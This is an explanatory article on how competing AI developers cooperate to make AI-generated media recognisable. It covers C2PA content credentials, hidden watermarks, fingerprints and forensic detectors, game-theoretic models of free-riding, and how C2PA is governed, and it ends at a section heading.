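# Rival AI developers cooperating to detect synthetic media: a test of safety coordination

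## How can AI-made media be recognised, and who has to act?

Synthetic media are images, video, audio or text that AI systems have made or substantially altered. The better examples are hard to spot by eye. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a review from the Chinese technology company Tencent, cites work in which viewers told AI-made faces from real ones with close to chance accuracy, and sometimes rated the AI-made faces as more trustworthy. In *Content Credentials* (2025), written with the British, Canadian and Australian cyber agencies, the US National Security Agency (NSA) names fraud and the impersonation of company leaders among the main threats. It also warns that once people know convincing fakes exist, a liar can dismiss a genuine recording as AI-made.

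Several of the competing companies that build AI media generators have worked together to make their output recognisable. Through an industry body, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), they write a shared standard for recording a file's provenance, meaning where it came from and how it has changed. Some have adopted a watermark developed by a rival, Google DeepMind. In February 2024 a group of them signed a pledge about deceptive AI content in that year's elections. For people who work on AI safety, these efforts are a test of whether rival developers can jointly provide a protection that reaches everyone, including people who use none of their products.

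Each effort involves up to three jobs. Marking means putting a signal on or in a file so that software can recognise it later. Detecting means examining a file for such a signal, or for traces that AI generation leaves behind. Labelling means showing the viewer a notice that the content is AI-made. Different organisations usually do these jobs, and one can succeed while the next fails. For example, a developer may mark every image it produces, but viewers will see no label if the platform never checks for the mark. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a voluntary code that accompanies the EU's AI law, uses the same terms and gives marking and detection to the companies that provide generators.

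### Signed metadata

When someone asks ChatGPT for a realistic picture of a flooded street, OpenAI adds two marks to the picture before the user receives it, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). One is a Content Credential, the signed provenance record defined by the C2PA standard. The other is SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark.

The credential is stored in the file alongside the image data. It lists claims about the picture, such as which tool made it and when, and includes a hash, a short code that software computes from the file's bytes and that changes if they change. OpenAI then signs the whole record with a cryptographic key. According to *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, software checks the credential by confirming that the signer's certificate is on a list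 of trusted signers, then recomputing the hash and comparing it with the one in the record. If both steps succeed, the file has not changed since signing.

That result is strong but narrow. It does not establish whether the signer's claims were accurate, and a correctly signed photograph can still mislead. The software also does not look for signs of AI. According to IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body, programs that read credentials only extract what the creator or publisher put there and check it for tampering.

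A screenshot defeats this method because it creates a new file without the record. Resizing an image, changing its format, or uploading it to a platform that discards metadata to save space or protect privacy can also remove the record, even when nobody intends to deceive. A missing credential therefore proves very little. The image of the flooded street may be a photograph from an ordinary phone, the output of a generator that doesn't attach credentials, or an OpenAI image that lost its credential in a messaging app.

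People in the field disagree about whether missing provenance should count against a piece of media. The NSA and its partners advise against trusting media less merely because it lacks provenance, since people have legitimate reasons to withhold it, such as privacy. IPTC hopes that missing provenance will one day be a warning sign. This would require near-universal adoption, and Young and colleagues expect their checking procedure to find no provenance in most files until C2PA spreads further.

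### Hidden watermarks

A watermark sits in the picture itself. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's version works. After the generator finishes an image, a second neural network, the encoder, changes the pixels by amounts too small to notice. A matching network, the decoder, later examines a copy of the image and returns a score for whether the mark is present. It can also recover a short hidden message, which may identify the service that made the image. Because the encoder works on finished pictures, a company can apply it to the output of any generator.

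The mark can survive a screenshot, which is its main advantage over metadata, but heavy compression, cropping or editing can make it unreadable. Some images never receive a readable mark. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* lists very simple pictures and very small AI edits as common reasons for an unclear result. When the decoder finds no mark, the picture may be real, may come from a generator that uses a different watermark or none, or may have lost its mark. OpenAI's public checking tool therefore gives no firm conclusion when it finds no mark.

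Decoders also sometimes detect watermarks in images that have none. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, tested openly available watermarks and found that the standard detector for TrustMark, an open system from Adobe, found a mark in 5.9 to 15.3% of unmarked images, depending on the variant. They advise checking for a specific expected message instead of any mark.

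A watermark holds much less information than a credential, but it can hold a reference number that leads to a stored copy of one. Young and colleagues worked through 60 combinations of results that a checker might get from metadata, watermark and fingerprint. Only 20 gave high confidence, and all of those relied on either a valid credential in the file or a watermark that leads to a stored credential whose hash matches the file. A screenshot of the flooded street may still carry the watermark, which is good evidence that OpenAI's tools produced or edited the picture, but its bytes no longer match the stored hash, so nobody can confirm that the rest of the picture is unaltered. Young and colleagues are also wary of showing the public a watermark result on its own, because a real photograph with a trivial AI touch-up may carry the same mark as an invented scene, and an unexplained "AI" notice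 would then discredit a true picture.

### Fingerprints and stored records

With fingerprinting, the developer computes a compact code from an image's appearance and stores it in a database, without adding anything to the image. When a copy turns up later, the developer computes its code and searches for a close match. Online safety teams already use the technique to find copies of known illegal images. OpenAI reported in *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) that its internal search tools, which built on a similar system for ChatGPT images, could trace videos back to Sora, the video product it closed in April 2026.

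Fingerprinting adds no mark to the picture that someone could strip out, but substantial alteration can still make a copy too different from the original to match. False matches also become more common as the database grows, because each search compares the copy with every entry. If the system wrongly matches one pair in ten million, a search among one million images gives a false match about one time in ten, and a search among ten million gives one false match on average. At that error rate, Kazempourradi and colleagues found that the best fingerprints recognised up to 75.5% of altered images, and the best one with a permissive licence recognised 65.0%. On a common set of altered copies, watermarks and fingerprints missed different images, but together they still recognised only 69%.

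A search that finds nothing shows only that the database holds no close match. Another company may have made the image, or the developer may have kept no record of it. Young and colleagues would reserve fingerprints for manual investigation of high-risk cases, where a person can compare the image with the possible match.

### Forensic classifiers

If the developer never marked or recorded the image, the checker has only the image to go on. A forensic classifier is a model trained on real and AI-made pictures to tell them apart by statistical traces in texture, colour or fine detail. It needs nothing from the generator's developer, so it is the main option for images from freely downloadable models whose users don't want to disclose anything.

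Its weakness is that the traces change with each generation of models. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AIGI-26*, assembled 253,200 images, half of them real and half from 26 generators of 2025 and 2026. They tested 15 published detectors on these images without retraining them. Most scored close to 50%, no better than chance, typically because they classified nearly everything as real. AIDE, for example, correctly classified 99.3% of the real images but caught only 0.1% of the AI-made ones. Retraining on 12,660 images from the same collection raised AIDE's accuracy from 49.7% to 87.1%, and the researchers' own new detector reached 88.5%. So the method can work on current images if someone keeps collecting samples from current generators.

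Newer detector designs may stay effective for longer. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) introduces FOX, a detector that scored 93.4 out of 100 on 14 generators released after December 2024. The score is roughly the chance that the detector ranks a random AI-made image as more suspicious than a random real one, so it is more forgiving than accuracy at a fixed cut-off. Results on images in circulation are less encouraging. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) tested six systems on 10,866 AI-made images from 2023 to 2025. The share they caught fell steadily, while false alarms stayed about level. Young and colleagues put Microsoft's in-house detectors at around 95% for familiar generators when nobody is trying to fool them.

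When fakes are rare, even a good classifier is often wrong about the images it flags. Jia and colleagues give the example of a detector that catches 90% of synthetic images and wrongly flags 1% of real ones, on a service where 1% of images are synthetic. Among 10,000 images, it flags 90 of the 100 fakes and 99 real pictures, so only about 48% of the flagged images are fake. An image that isn't flagged may still be synthetic, because it may come from a generator the classifier wasn't trained on. Young and colleagues add that as a detector becomes more accurate, people trust it more and its remaining misses do more damage.

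### Who has to act

Several people handle the flooded-street file between OpenAI's servers and a stranger's phone, and the four methods require different things of them.

| Method | Before the image spreads | While it spreads | When someone checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | The developer or camera maker signs the file | Editing software and platforms keep the record intact | Anyone with standard software and the list of trusted signers |
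| Hidden watermark | The developer embeds the mark | Nobody, unless the edits are heavy | Whoever holds the matching decoder, or has access to it |
| Fingerprint | The developer stores a code for each image | Nobody, unless the edits are heavy | Whoever runs the database, or has access to it |
| Forensic classifier | Nobody | Nobody | Anyone with an up-to-date classifier |

Makers of cameras and editing software appear in the first row because credentials are also meant for real photographs. Leica, Nikon, Canon and Sony sell cameras that can sign pictures as they are taken, and Google's Pixel 10 phones do the same. Adobe's Photoshop can add edits to the credentials, so that a later reader sees both the original source and the changes.

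Platforms have the most power over whether credentials reach viewers. TikTok reads credentials on upload and automatically labels files whose credentials declare AI generation. LinkedIn shows a "cr" pin that viewers can click for details, but according to IPTC it strips the credential from the image it displays, so a viewer who saves that image cannot check it independently. Elsewhere, most people see no credentials unless they install a browser extension.

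That leaves journalists, fact-checkers and curious users to check. 9to5Google reported that Google has put checks for AI-made media into its Gemini app and into phone search tools such as Lens and Circle to Search. People still have to suspect an image before they use these checks.

### Marks that only their maker can read

Anyone can read a valid credential because C2PA publishes its format. But according to IPTC, companies keep their watermarking systems proprietary because anyone who knows the algorithm can reverse-engineer the mark. Young and colleagues recommend extra safeguards before anyone opens a watermark detector to the public. A company can reserve its decoder for its own staff, license it to trusted parties such as newsrooms and platforms, or release it to everyone.

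The cautious choice protects the watermark but makes it much less useful to others. A journalist with a picture of unknown origin can upload it to OpenAI's tool, which OpenAI designed to detect only signals from its own products, then to Google's, and so on, but each negative result rules out little. Each check also requires giving the file to the company that made the watermark, as the trade publication PPC Land notes of SynthID, and a reporter with sensitive material may not want to share it.

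The difficulty for a platform is scale. Gowal and colleagues expect decoders eventually to check most of the content that people share on the web, far more often than encoders mark anything. A platform cannot do this by uploading files one at a time to a rival's website. For each watermark in use, it needs either the rival's decoder or a high-volume service that the rival agrees to run. C2PA's list of approved methods for finding a lost credential held 44 watermarks and 9 fingerprints in September 2026, and IPTC reports that the standard requires checking software to query every watermarking system on the list.

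One proposed remedy is to add a simple open watermark on top of the secret one, directing software to the company that holds the right decoder. C2PA describes the idea in its guidance but has not made it part of the standard. An earlier draft of the EU code required a watermark that anyone could read, but according to the law firm Freshfields, the final text made this one of several options. A developer that opens its decoder puts its own watermark at greater risk, while much of the benefit goes to other companies' platforms and users.

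## What kind of cooperation problem is this?

Economists expect a company to supply too little of a protection when it bears the cost and others get most of the benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* quotes an eighteenth-century example from the philosopher David Hume. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share because each sees that the project fails if he doesn't do his part, but a thousand neighbours can't, because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the rest.

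The economist Mancur Olson built a general theory around this problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He defined a public good as something that nobody can feasibly withhold from the rest of a group once one member has it. Economists usually add that one person's use leaves no less for others, as with clean air. Free-riding means enjoying such a good without helping to supply it. Olson concluded that self-interested members of a large group will not supply a public good, even if they all want it, unless someone compels them or offers each contributor a separate reward. Small groups sometimes supply one voluntarily.

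Detection is a public good for some groups and not for others. Olson's example is a parade, which people whose windows overlook the route can watch for free, while others have to buy a seat in the stands. Anyone can read a Content Credential, so a developer that attaches them can't stop its competitors from benefiting, whereas one that keeps its watermark decoder in-house can. But every developer benefits when the public can still trust what it sees online, including developers that mark nothing. That trust matters to them because a scandal over one company's fakes may lead to complaints and strict laws that affect them all.

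Game theorists say that a player cooperates when it contributes and defects when it doesn't. For real companies, "defection" fits best when a company agreed to do something and then didn't. A company that never agreed is staying out, though it may still be free-riding.

### Benefits that add up

Suppose five developers each make a fifth of all synthetic media, and marking its output costs a firm 3 in engineering work and lost customers. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. Each firm decides for itself and cares only about its own payoff, though real companies have other motives too. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, also assume profit-seeking firms, but as a kind of worst case that they do not find plausible.

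In the simplest version, each firm that marks gives every firm, itself included, a benefit of 1. A firm that marks spends 3 and gets 1 back, so marking loses it 2 however many others mark. Nobody marks, and everyone ends up with 0. If all five marked, each would receive 5, spend 3 and gain 2.

This is a prisoner's dilemma. In the story behind the name, each of two prisoners does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both confess than if both stay silent. In the definition given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a player does best by defecting alone, next best when everyone cooperates, worse when everyone defects, and worst by cooperating alone. For one of the five developers, these outcomes are worth 4, 2, 0 and −2. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) describes watermarking in almost these terms. Each company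 makes its own product more appealing by not watermarking, so companies either don't watermark or don't do it thoroughly, although society, and perhaps the industry, would benefit if all did.

Companies make this choice repeatedly, however. Suppose the five firms choose every month, and each promises to keep marking only while all the others do. A firm that stops gets 4 instead of 2 for one month and 0 from then on. It does better by stopping only if it values each month's payoff at less than half of the same payoff a month earlier. Askell and colleagues argue more generally that rewards and retaliation over repeated rounds make cooperation easier. But if one firm stops and the other four carry on, each of the four still gets 1, which it would lose by retaliating, so a firm may stop because it guesses that the others won't retaliate. Retaliation also depends on the others noticing that the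 firm has stopped.

### All or nothing

Now suppose that every firm receives 5, but only if all five mark. If they all do, each again comes out 2 ahead. A firm that expects the other four to mark should mark too, since holding out would leave it with 0. If it expects even one firm to hold out, it should not mark, because it would lose 3 and receive nothing. Both "all five mark" and "nobody marks" are stable, meaning that no firm can do better by changing only its own choice.

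In an assurance game, each side cooperates if it is sure that the others will. The economist Amartya Sen (1967), in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*, used the term "assurance problem" to distinguish this situation from one in which people would defect even if they were sure that others would cooperate. Game theorists also call it a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either can catch a hare alone.

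If a firm thinks each of the other four will mark with the same probability, independently of the rest, it gains from marking on average only when that probability is above about 88%. At 50%, the chance that all four mark is one in sixteen, and marking leaves the firm about 2.7 worse off on average. So all five firms may fail to reach an outcome they all want.

The firms can solve this problem by deciding in turn and in public. If four firms have visibly marked their output, the fifth gains by marking its own. The fourth firm knows this, so it marks too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. Taking turns doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma above, because the last firm would still lose 2 by marking.

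The all-or-nothing version is also the simplest example of a weakest-link good, in which the lowest contribution determines the total for everyone. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared this rule with the usual one, under which contributions add up, and a "best-shot" rule, under which only the largest contribution counts. He found that groups fall less far short of what they need under the weakest-link rule than when contributions add up, because a firm that shirks loses the good for itself too. They fall further short under the best-shot rule. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, confirmed this ordering in laboratory games in which players moved one after another.

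### Four out of five

In a third version, every firm receives 5 once four firms mark. If four mark and one doesn't, each of the four gains 2 and the holdout gains 5. None of the four will stop, because the benefit would vanish, and the holdout won't join, because it would give up 3 for something it already has. The outcome in which no firm marks is also stable.

| How the benefit arises | Nobody marks | All five mark | Four mark: each marker gets | Four mark: the holdout gets | Stable outcomes |
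|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each marker gives every firm 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | Nobody marks |
| Every firm gets 5 if all five mark | 0 | 2 | −3 | 0 | Nobody, or all five |
| Every firm gets 5 once four mark | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 | Nobody, or any four |

The difficulty with a threshold is deciding who gets to hold out. A firm's own mark matters only if exactly three of the other four are marking, so marking is worthwhile only if the chance of that is above 60%. If the firm assumes that the others will each mark independently with the same probability, the chance is never more than about 42%. The firms therefore need an agreement, or at least a way to see who has already joined. But moving first favours a firm that wants to stay out. If it publicly commits to doing so before the others decide, the threshold can be met only if all four of them mark, and the firm still gets its 5.

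Olson would call these five developers an "intermediate" group. None gains enough to provide the good alone, but the group is small enough for each to notice what the others do. He thought such groups might or might not provide the good. A group is "privileged" when at least one member gains so much that it would provide some of the good even if it had to pay for all of it. In the adding-up version, a developer that got more than 3 back from its own marking would do the marking regardless of what its rivals did, and the smaller firms would benefit for free. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

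### Private rewards and fines

Olson's remedy for groups that will not act on their own is a "selective incentive", a reward that only contributors receive or a punishment that only non-contributors suffer. In the adding-up version, marking loses a firm 2. If a firm that marks also gains 2.5 privately, perhaps from customers who prefer marked output, it comes out 0.5 ahead by marking, whatever the others do. A fine of 4 for not marking also makes marking the better choice, because losing 2 is better than losing 4. With the fine, all five firms mark, nobody pays it, and each firm ends up 2 ahead.

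Olson argued that in a large group, the incentive must be worth more than the member's whole share of the cost. Five firms need a smaller incentive, because each gets 1 back from its own marking, so any incentive above 2 is enough. But a fine works only if the authorities catch enough offenders. If the fine is 4, a firm that expects to escape it more than half the time is better off not marking.

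Private rewards can also go to the wrong behaviour. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) argues that companies can gain reputation by announcing watermarking projects without disclosing technical details or letting anyone check the results. If the 2.5 comes from the announcement, a firm gets it whether or not it marks anything, and marking still leaves it 2 worse off.

Askell and colleagues discuss two American industries that tried to police themselves. Observers generally consider the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice, more successful than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. One possible reason is that the institute has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor the scheme and impose meaningful penalties.

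### Which version does marking resemble?

A positive result fits the adding-up version. Finding OpenAI's mark on a picture is useful to a journalist even if no other developer marks anything, and each further developer that marks its output makes more synthetic media recognisable.

A negative result, where a checker finds no mark, is closer to a weakest-link problem, because a missing mark proves that an image is real only if every developer marks. Suppose a checker receives 100 images, 50 of them real and 10 from each of the five developers, and that marks never fail. If nobody marks, an unmarked image has a 50% chance of being synthetic. If one developer marks, 40 of the 90 unmarked images are synthetic, or 44%. If four do, 10 of 60 are, or 17%, and if all five do, none are. The fifth developer therefore lowers the chance by about three times as much as the first.

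This assumes that people keep using the same generators, but anyone who wants to deceive can switch to the developer that doesn't mark its output. If all deceivers switched, all 50 fakes would be unmarked, and the other four developers' spending would catch none of them. Marking is therefore nearly a pure weakest-link good against deliberate deception, because a single generator without marks is enough to defeat it. Free-riding matters less with careless users, who don't choose a generator for its lack of marks.

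The threshold version fits platforms best. A platform has to build software for reading credentials whether one developer attaches them or five do, so it has little reason to start until enough of the files it receives carry them. Forensic classifiers are more like Hirshleifer's best-shot case, because a second detector that works no better than the first adds nothing. If a detector costs 3 to build and publishing it gives every firm 4, one firm will build it, but each would rather another firm did.

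Marking also differs from the example in ways that could make cooperation easier or harder. A company whose marking costs are small enough may face no dilemma. In the adding-up version, a firm whose cost was under 1 would mark without any encouragement. But real developers compete for customers, unlike the firms in the example. Olson noted that rivals usually want fewer firms in their market, yet welcome every member when they pursue a shared aim such as a tax cut. Marking involves both competition and a shared aim. If a holdout's unmarked product took business worth more than 2 from each of the four firms that mark, those four would be worse off than if nobody had marked, even with the threshold met.

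Marking also has a drawback for companies that the example leaves out, because a mark is evidence that a particular company's tool made a particular fake. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that providers have little motivation to produce such evidence, although viewers want it. It predicts that companies will resist rules that make them label individual items more than rules that make them disclose overall statistics.

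### What favours cooperation between AI firms

Askell and colleagues, all then at OpenAI, asked what would lead AI companies to keep investing in safety when cutting corners would let them move faster. They count a company as cooperating if it maintains an acceptable level of investment in responsible development and defecting if it doesn't. Companies that cooperate in this sense can still compete on products.

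Their analysis compares two expected payoffs. Let p be the probability a firm gives to the others cooperating. Let a be its payoff if everyone cooperates, b if it cooperates alone, c if it defects while the others cooperate, and d if everyone defects. The firm should cooperate when

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

Five factors make this more likely:

- *High Trust*: the firm is more confident that the others will cooperate (a higher p).
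- *Shared Upside*: it expects more from mutual cooperation (a higher a).
- *Low Exposure*: it expects to lose less if it cooperates and the others don't (a higher b).
- *Low Advantage*: it expects to gain less by defecting while the others cooperate (a lower c).
- *Shared Downside*: it expects a worse result if everyone defects (a lower d).

Treating the other four developers as a single player shows how the factors interact. In the all-or-nothing version, a is 2, b is −3, and c and d are both 0, so a firm should mark if it thinks the chance that all the others will mark is above 60%. If it could recover some of its spending when the others failed to follow, so that b was −1, the threshold would fall to one in three. In the adding-up version, a is 2, b is −2, c is 4 and d is 0, and no value of p satisfies the inequality. Trust alone can't help there, because even a firm certain that its rivals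 will mark does better by defecting, so the payoffs have to change first.

Marking makes it fairly easy for companies to trust each other. A company can check whether a competitor is marking its pictures by generating one with the competitor's product and reading its credential, which takes a minute. It can't check for a watermark this way unless the competitor shares its decoder. Advantage, the gain from defecting, is harder to judge because it depends on how many customers would leave for a product without marks. Askell and colleagues point out that regulation and liability affect two of the factors, by making defection less profitable for the firm that defects and worse for all firms. Close competition makes cooperation harder because a small lead is worth more.

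They also list what their model leaves out: cooperation comes in degrees, companies can defect without meaning to, and rivals may be unable to tell whether a company has kept an agreement. All of this applies to marking. A developer may sign its images but not its video, or use a watermark that ordinary editing destroys, and its competitors may disagree about whether that breaks the agreement.

### Is this an AI safety problem?

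Askell and colleagues argue that responsible development means addressing structural risks as well as accidents and misuse. Structural risks arise when a technology harms the wider environment in ways that no single accident or misuse explains, for example by reducing trust in online sources. This harm is so diffuse that a court could hardly hold any one company liable for it, so they expect companies to invest too little in preventing it. Synthetic media can also be used for fraud and impersonation, which are misuse in the ordinary sense. On this view, helping people recognise synthetic media is a safety measure that companies are likely to neglect if left alone.

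People who worry mainly about catastrophe can accept all of this and still think the example tells them little. Askell and colleagues themselves say that the risk of irreversible catastrophic harm from a responsibly developed system must generally be very low. Even a perfect marking scheme would hardly change that risk, because watermarking a model's pictures doesn't make the model less able to help someone build a weapon.

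Slowing AI development also requires a different sacrifice from marking synthetic media. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. The key variable is how far the leading firm has moved ahead of safety research. A firm that slows down in this model loses ground in the race, whereas a firm that marks its AI-generated pictures can go on building stronger models as fast as before. Repeated interaction may also do less to support cooperation in such a race. Askell and colleagues note that if AI progress is very rapid, the firms' situation may be closer to a game played once, with no later rounds in which to reward or punish anyone.

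Detection is still worth studying because developers face similar incentives there and in AI safety more broadly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that free-riding leads companies to invest too little in AI safety even when all of them recognise the collective benefit. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of research on AI safety and AI ethics, found that papers on race incentives largely agree that competition weakens safety precautions. The papers disagree mainly about whether cooperation between developers and states can be made credible and enforceable. Outsiders can see what rival developers commit to on marking synthetic media and check some of those commitments.

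Higher stakes do not necessarily make cooperation harder. Hirshleifer suggested that people behave so unselfishly in disasters because disasters come close to weakest-link conditions, in which a community's survival may depend on each person doing his duty. Developers who believed that one careless firm could ruin them all would be in something like the all-or-nothing game, where each wants to cooperate if the others will. But in that game, a firm that is sure one rival will defect has no reason to cooperate.

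## How did competitors agree on one provenance standard?

The AI developers that attach Content Credentials joined a project that other companies had already started, rather than negotiating a standard among themselves. In 2019 Adobe announced the Content Authenticity Initiative with the New York Times and Twitter, to develop a way to show where a picture came from and how people had changed it. Around the same time, the BBC and Microsoft led Project Origin, which aimed to let readers confirm that a news report came from the outlet it named. According to C2PA's charter, both projects informed its work.

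C2PA began on 22 February 2021. C2PA's *News* lists its founders as Adobe, the BBC, Microsoft, the chip companies Arm and Intel, and Truepic, which sells tools for verifying photographs. Most of them didn't compete with one another, and ChatGPT's release was almost two years away. The initiative continues alongside C2PA. As IPTC explains, people often use the two names interchangeably, but C2PA writes the specification. The initiative promotes the standard and provides free software for using it.

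C2PA released a draft in September 2021 and the first full specification in January 2022. Twitter, Sony and the advertising group Publicis joined its steering committee between 2021 and 2023. In 2024, four large AI developers joined in a little over seven months. Google joined on 8 February, OpenAI on 7 May, Meta on 5 September and Amazon a week later. Microsoft was already a member, so the committee then included five of the biggest rivals in AI.

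By then the format was two years old, and the newcomers only had to decide whether to accept it, which is easier than the decisions in the games above. A developer that wants to attach provenance has good reason to use the same format as others, because platforms and newsrooms then need only one program to read everyone's files. But agreeing on a format doesn't settle whether each company will build it into its products. When Google joined, C2PA said only that the company was exploring how to use credentials in its products in future. Google already had its own method, SynthID, and described the standard as building on that work. OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* announced the company's membership, together with new tools to help researchers identify content from its own products.

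TikTok moved up from a lower tier to the steering committee in July 2026. By then it had labelled over 3 billion items as AI-generated, C2PA (2026) reported. That total includes items TikTok recognised by watermark and items creators labelled themselves, so it doesn't show how many files arrived with credentials.

Other companies have reduced their role. The November 2026 version of C2PA's *Membership* lists the founders Arm and Intel in lower tiers. Twitter no longer has its steering seat, though a member listed as "X" is in the free tier. Apple and Anthropic are not listed.

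### How a credential records a file's history

Suppose a photographer uses a camera that supports the standard to take a picture of a flooded street, then removes a lamp-post with an AI tool in Photoshop.

The camera's software first writes a set of statements about the picture, which C2PA calls assertions. One holds the hash of the image data, and others might give the time and place or hold a thumbnail. An example in a presentation by LF Decentralized Trust (2025), part of the Linux Foundation, also included the creator's identity and a statement about using the work to train AI. If an AI generator had made the picture, an assertion would identify it as AI-generated with a standard term from a list that IPTC maintains.

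The software then gathers the assertions into a claim, which lists each one with its hash, and signs the claim with a secret key. It attaches a certificate, in which a certification authority vouches for whoever holds the key. Websites prove their identity with the same kind of certificate. The assertions, claim and signature together make up a manifest, the technical name for a Content Credential. Because the signature covers the hashes, the check fails if anyone alters an assertion afterwards. The certificate gives evidence of which tool made the claim, but it doesn't identify the photographer unless she chooses to add that information.

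When she saves the edited picture, Photoshop writes a second manifest. One assertion in it lists the edits, including the AI one, and another names the original photo as an "ingredient". The camera's manifest stays in the file next to the new one. A montage can have several ingredients, each with its own history. The edited file no longer contains the original pixels, so a later reader can't recompute their hash. Instead, Photoshop records the result of the check it made when she imported the photo, and later readers have to rely on Adobe's software for that check.

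A program that doesn't support the standard breaks the provenance chain, either by changing the image but keeping the old manifest or by dropping the manifest. C2PA acknowledges that its design doesn't protect against complete removal of the manifest.

A checking program can reach three levels of confidence:

- *Well-formed*: the manifest has the right structure.
- *Valid*: the signature is genuine and the hashes match, so nobody has altered the file or the manifest since the signing.
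- *Trusted*: the manifest is valid, and its certificate also leads back to an authority on C2PA's trust list.

The last level matters most against a deliberate faker. Anyone can create a certificate and sign a manifest stating that an AI-made picture came from a Sony camera. The signature and hashes would be valid, but the certificate would not trace back to the trust list. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*, the list contains certification authorities, which issue certificates to products that C2PA has accepted. C2PA also keeps a list of time-stamping authorities. A trusted time stamp shows that the software signed the file before its certificate expired. Without one, an old photograph can fail the check because the certificate has since expired.

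### Who decides, and on what terms

Whoever controls the trust list decides whose signatures count, so rivals need some assurance that none of them can take it over. C2PA is legally a project of the Joint Development Foundation, a nonprofit within the Linux Foundation that supplies ready-made contracts for groups writing shared standards. Each member of the steering committee appoints one representative, and the committee tries to decide by consensus. If it can't, a decision needs the votes of three-quarters of the active members, with one vote per company. In November 2026 the committee had 11 members: Adobe, Amazon, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Publicis, Sony, TikTok and Truepic. If all are active, a contested decision needs nine votes, so any three companies can block it together but no company can block it alone.

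| Tier | How to join | Annual fee | Role | Members, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | By invitation | $35,000 | Approves specifications, votes, joins any working group | 11 |
| General | By application | $5,000 | Votes in working groups | 37 |
| Contributor | Open | None | Joins the working groups that the committee opens to it, without a vote | Hundreds |

The fees are listed in the October 2025 edition of the Joint Development Foundation's *Background and Membership Agreement Package Instructions* (2025). The steering fee was $27,000 in a version from a few months earlier. Members in the two paying tiers must also belong to the Linux Foundation, which costs extra. At these rates C2PA would collect about $570,000 a year from its members, a trivial sum for companies of this size. The free tier includes several competing makers of AI video, among them Runway, Synthesia and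 HeyGen.

Patents could have caused more trouble than fees. A company could help write the standard, wait until everyone depended on it, and then demand payment for a patent that nobody could avoid using. C2PA's rules mostly prevent this. Companies in the technical working group agree to license any patents essential to the specification without charge, on terms borrowed from the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets the standards for web pages. A company can exclude a particular patent, but it has to announce this while the specification is still a draft, so that the others can design around it. A company that leaves is still bound for whatever was in the drafts before it left. Patent holders that never joined are not bound by these rules.

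The free licence also covers non-members, so a company can build products on the standard without paying C2PA. In Olson's terms, the members deliberately made the specification a public good and gave up the chance to charge free-riders. That makes sense for a format, because each additional user makes it more useful to its backers.

### What members must do, and what they get

Membership requires little. A member pays its fee, follows the patent rules in any working group it joins, keeps to a code of conduct and doesn't publicise unpublished drafts without permission. It can leave at any time by written notice. Under the July 2025 version of the agreement, no member had to announce or market any product based on the standard, and members were free to develop competing ones. Because many members compete, the agreement also barred them from discussing prices or dividing up customers.

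A steering member that attaches no credentials to its output therefore breaks no promise to C2PA. It may be free-riding, in the previous section's terms, but it is not defecting. This helps explain why so many rivals could sign up. Askell and colleagues' Low Exposure condition holds almost completely, because a company that joins while its competitors do nothing loses only a small fee and some staff time. It also means that a long membership list is weak evidence that members mark their output. Companies that do more than the agreement requires do so by choice or because of some other commitment.

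In return, paying members get a vote on the specification, and steering members approve the final text. This lets a company object to a requirement its products would struggle to meet. Members also see drafts early, which helps them plan. Some have another commercial reason to take part. DigiCert, a general member, sells certificates, and every accepted product that creates credentials needs a certificate that traces back to the trust list.

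### The conformance programme

C2PA at first had no formal way to confirm that a product followed the specification. Checking software relied on an unofficial trust list before the official one replaced it, according to a C2PA white paper (2025). C2PA opened the conformance programme that decides who gets onto the official list in June 2025, more than three years after the first specification.

To take part, a company signs a legal agreement and submits evidence such as diagrams and documentation, then answers questions from the programme's staff, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*. C2PA lists accepted products in a registry that anyone can search online with the Conformance Explorer. The programme covers products that create or read credentials, as well as certification authorities. Rivals, journalists and regulators can check whether a product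 has passed, which makes this part of the system easier to monitor than a general promise to support provenance.

C2PA set two security levels. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* reports that Google's Pixel 10 phone was the first device to reach the higher one. A Google employee, an Arm employee and the article's author co-chaired the task force that designed the programme. Such close involvement is normal in industry standards, and it benefits companies because those that write the requirements know early what their products will have to do.

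The checks were light at first. According to Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), a summary of a talk by Scott Perry, who works on the programme, applicants in the first phase declared for themselves that they met the requirements, because audits were complex and C2PA wanted to launch quickly. Staff review the evidence companies submit, but this is weaker than having an inspector test the product, and much weaker than the nuclear industry's plant inspections.

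### How widely people use it

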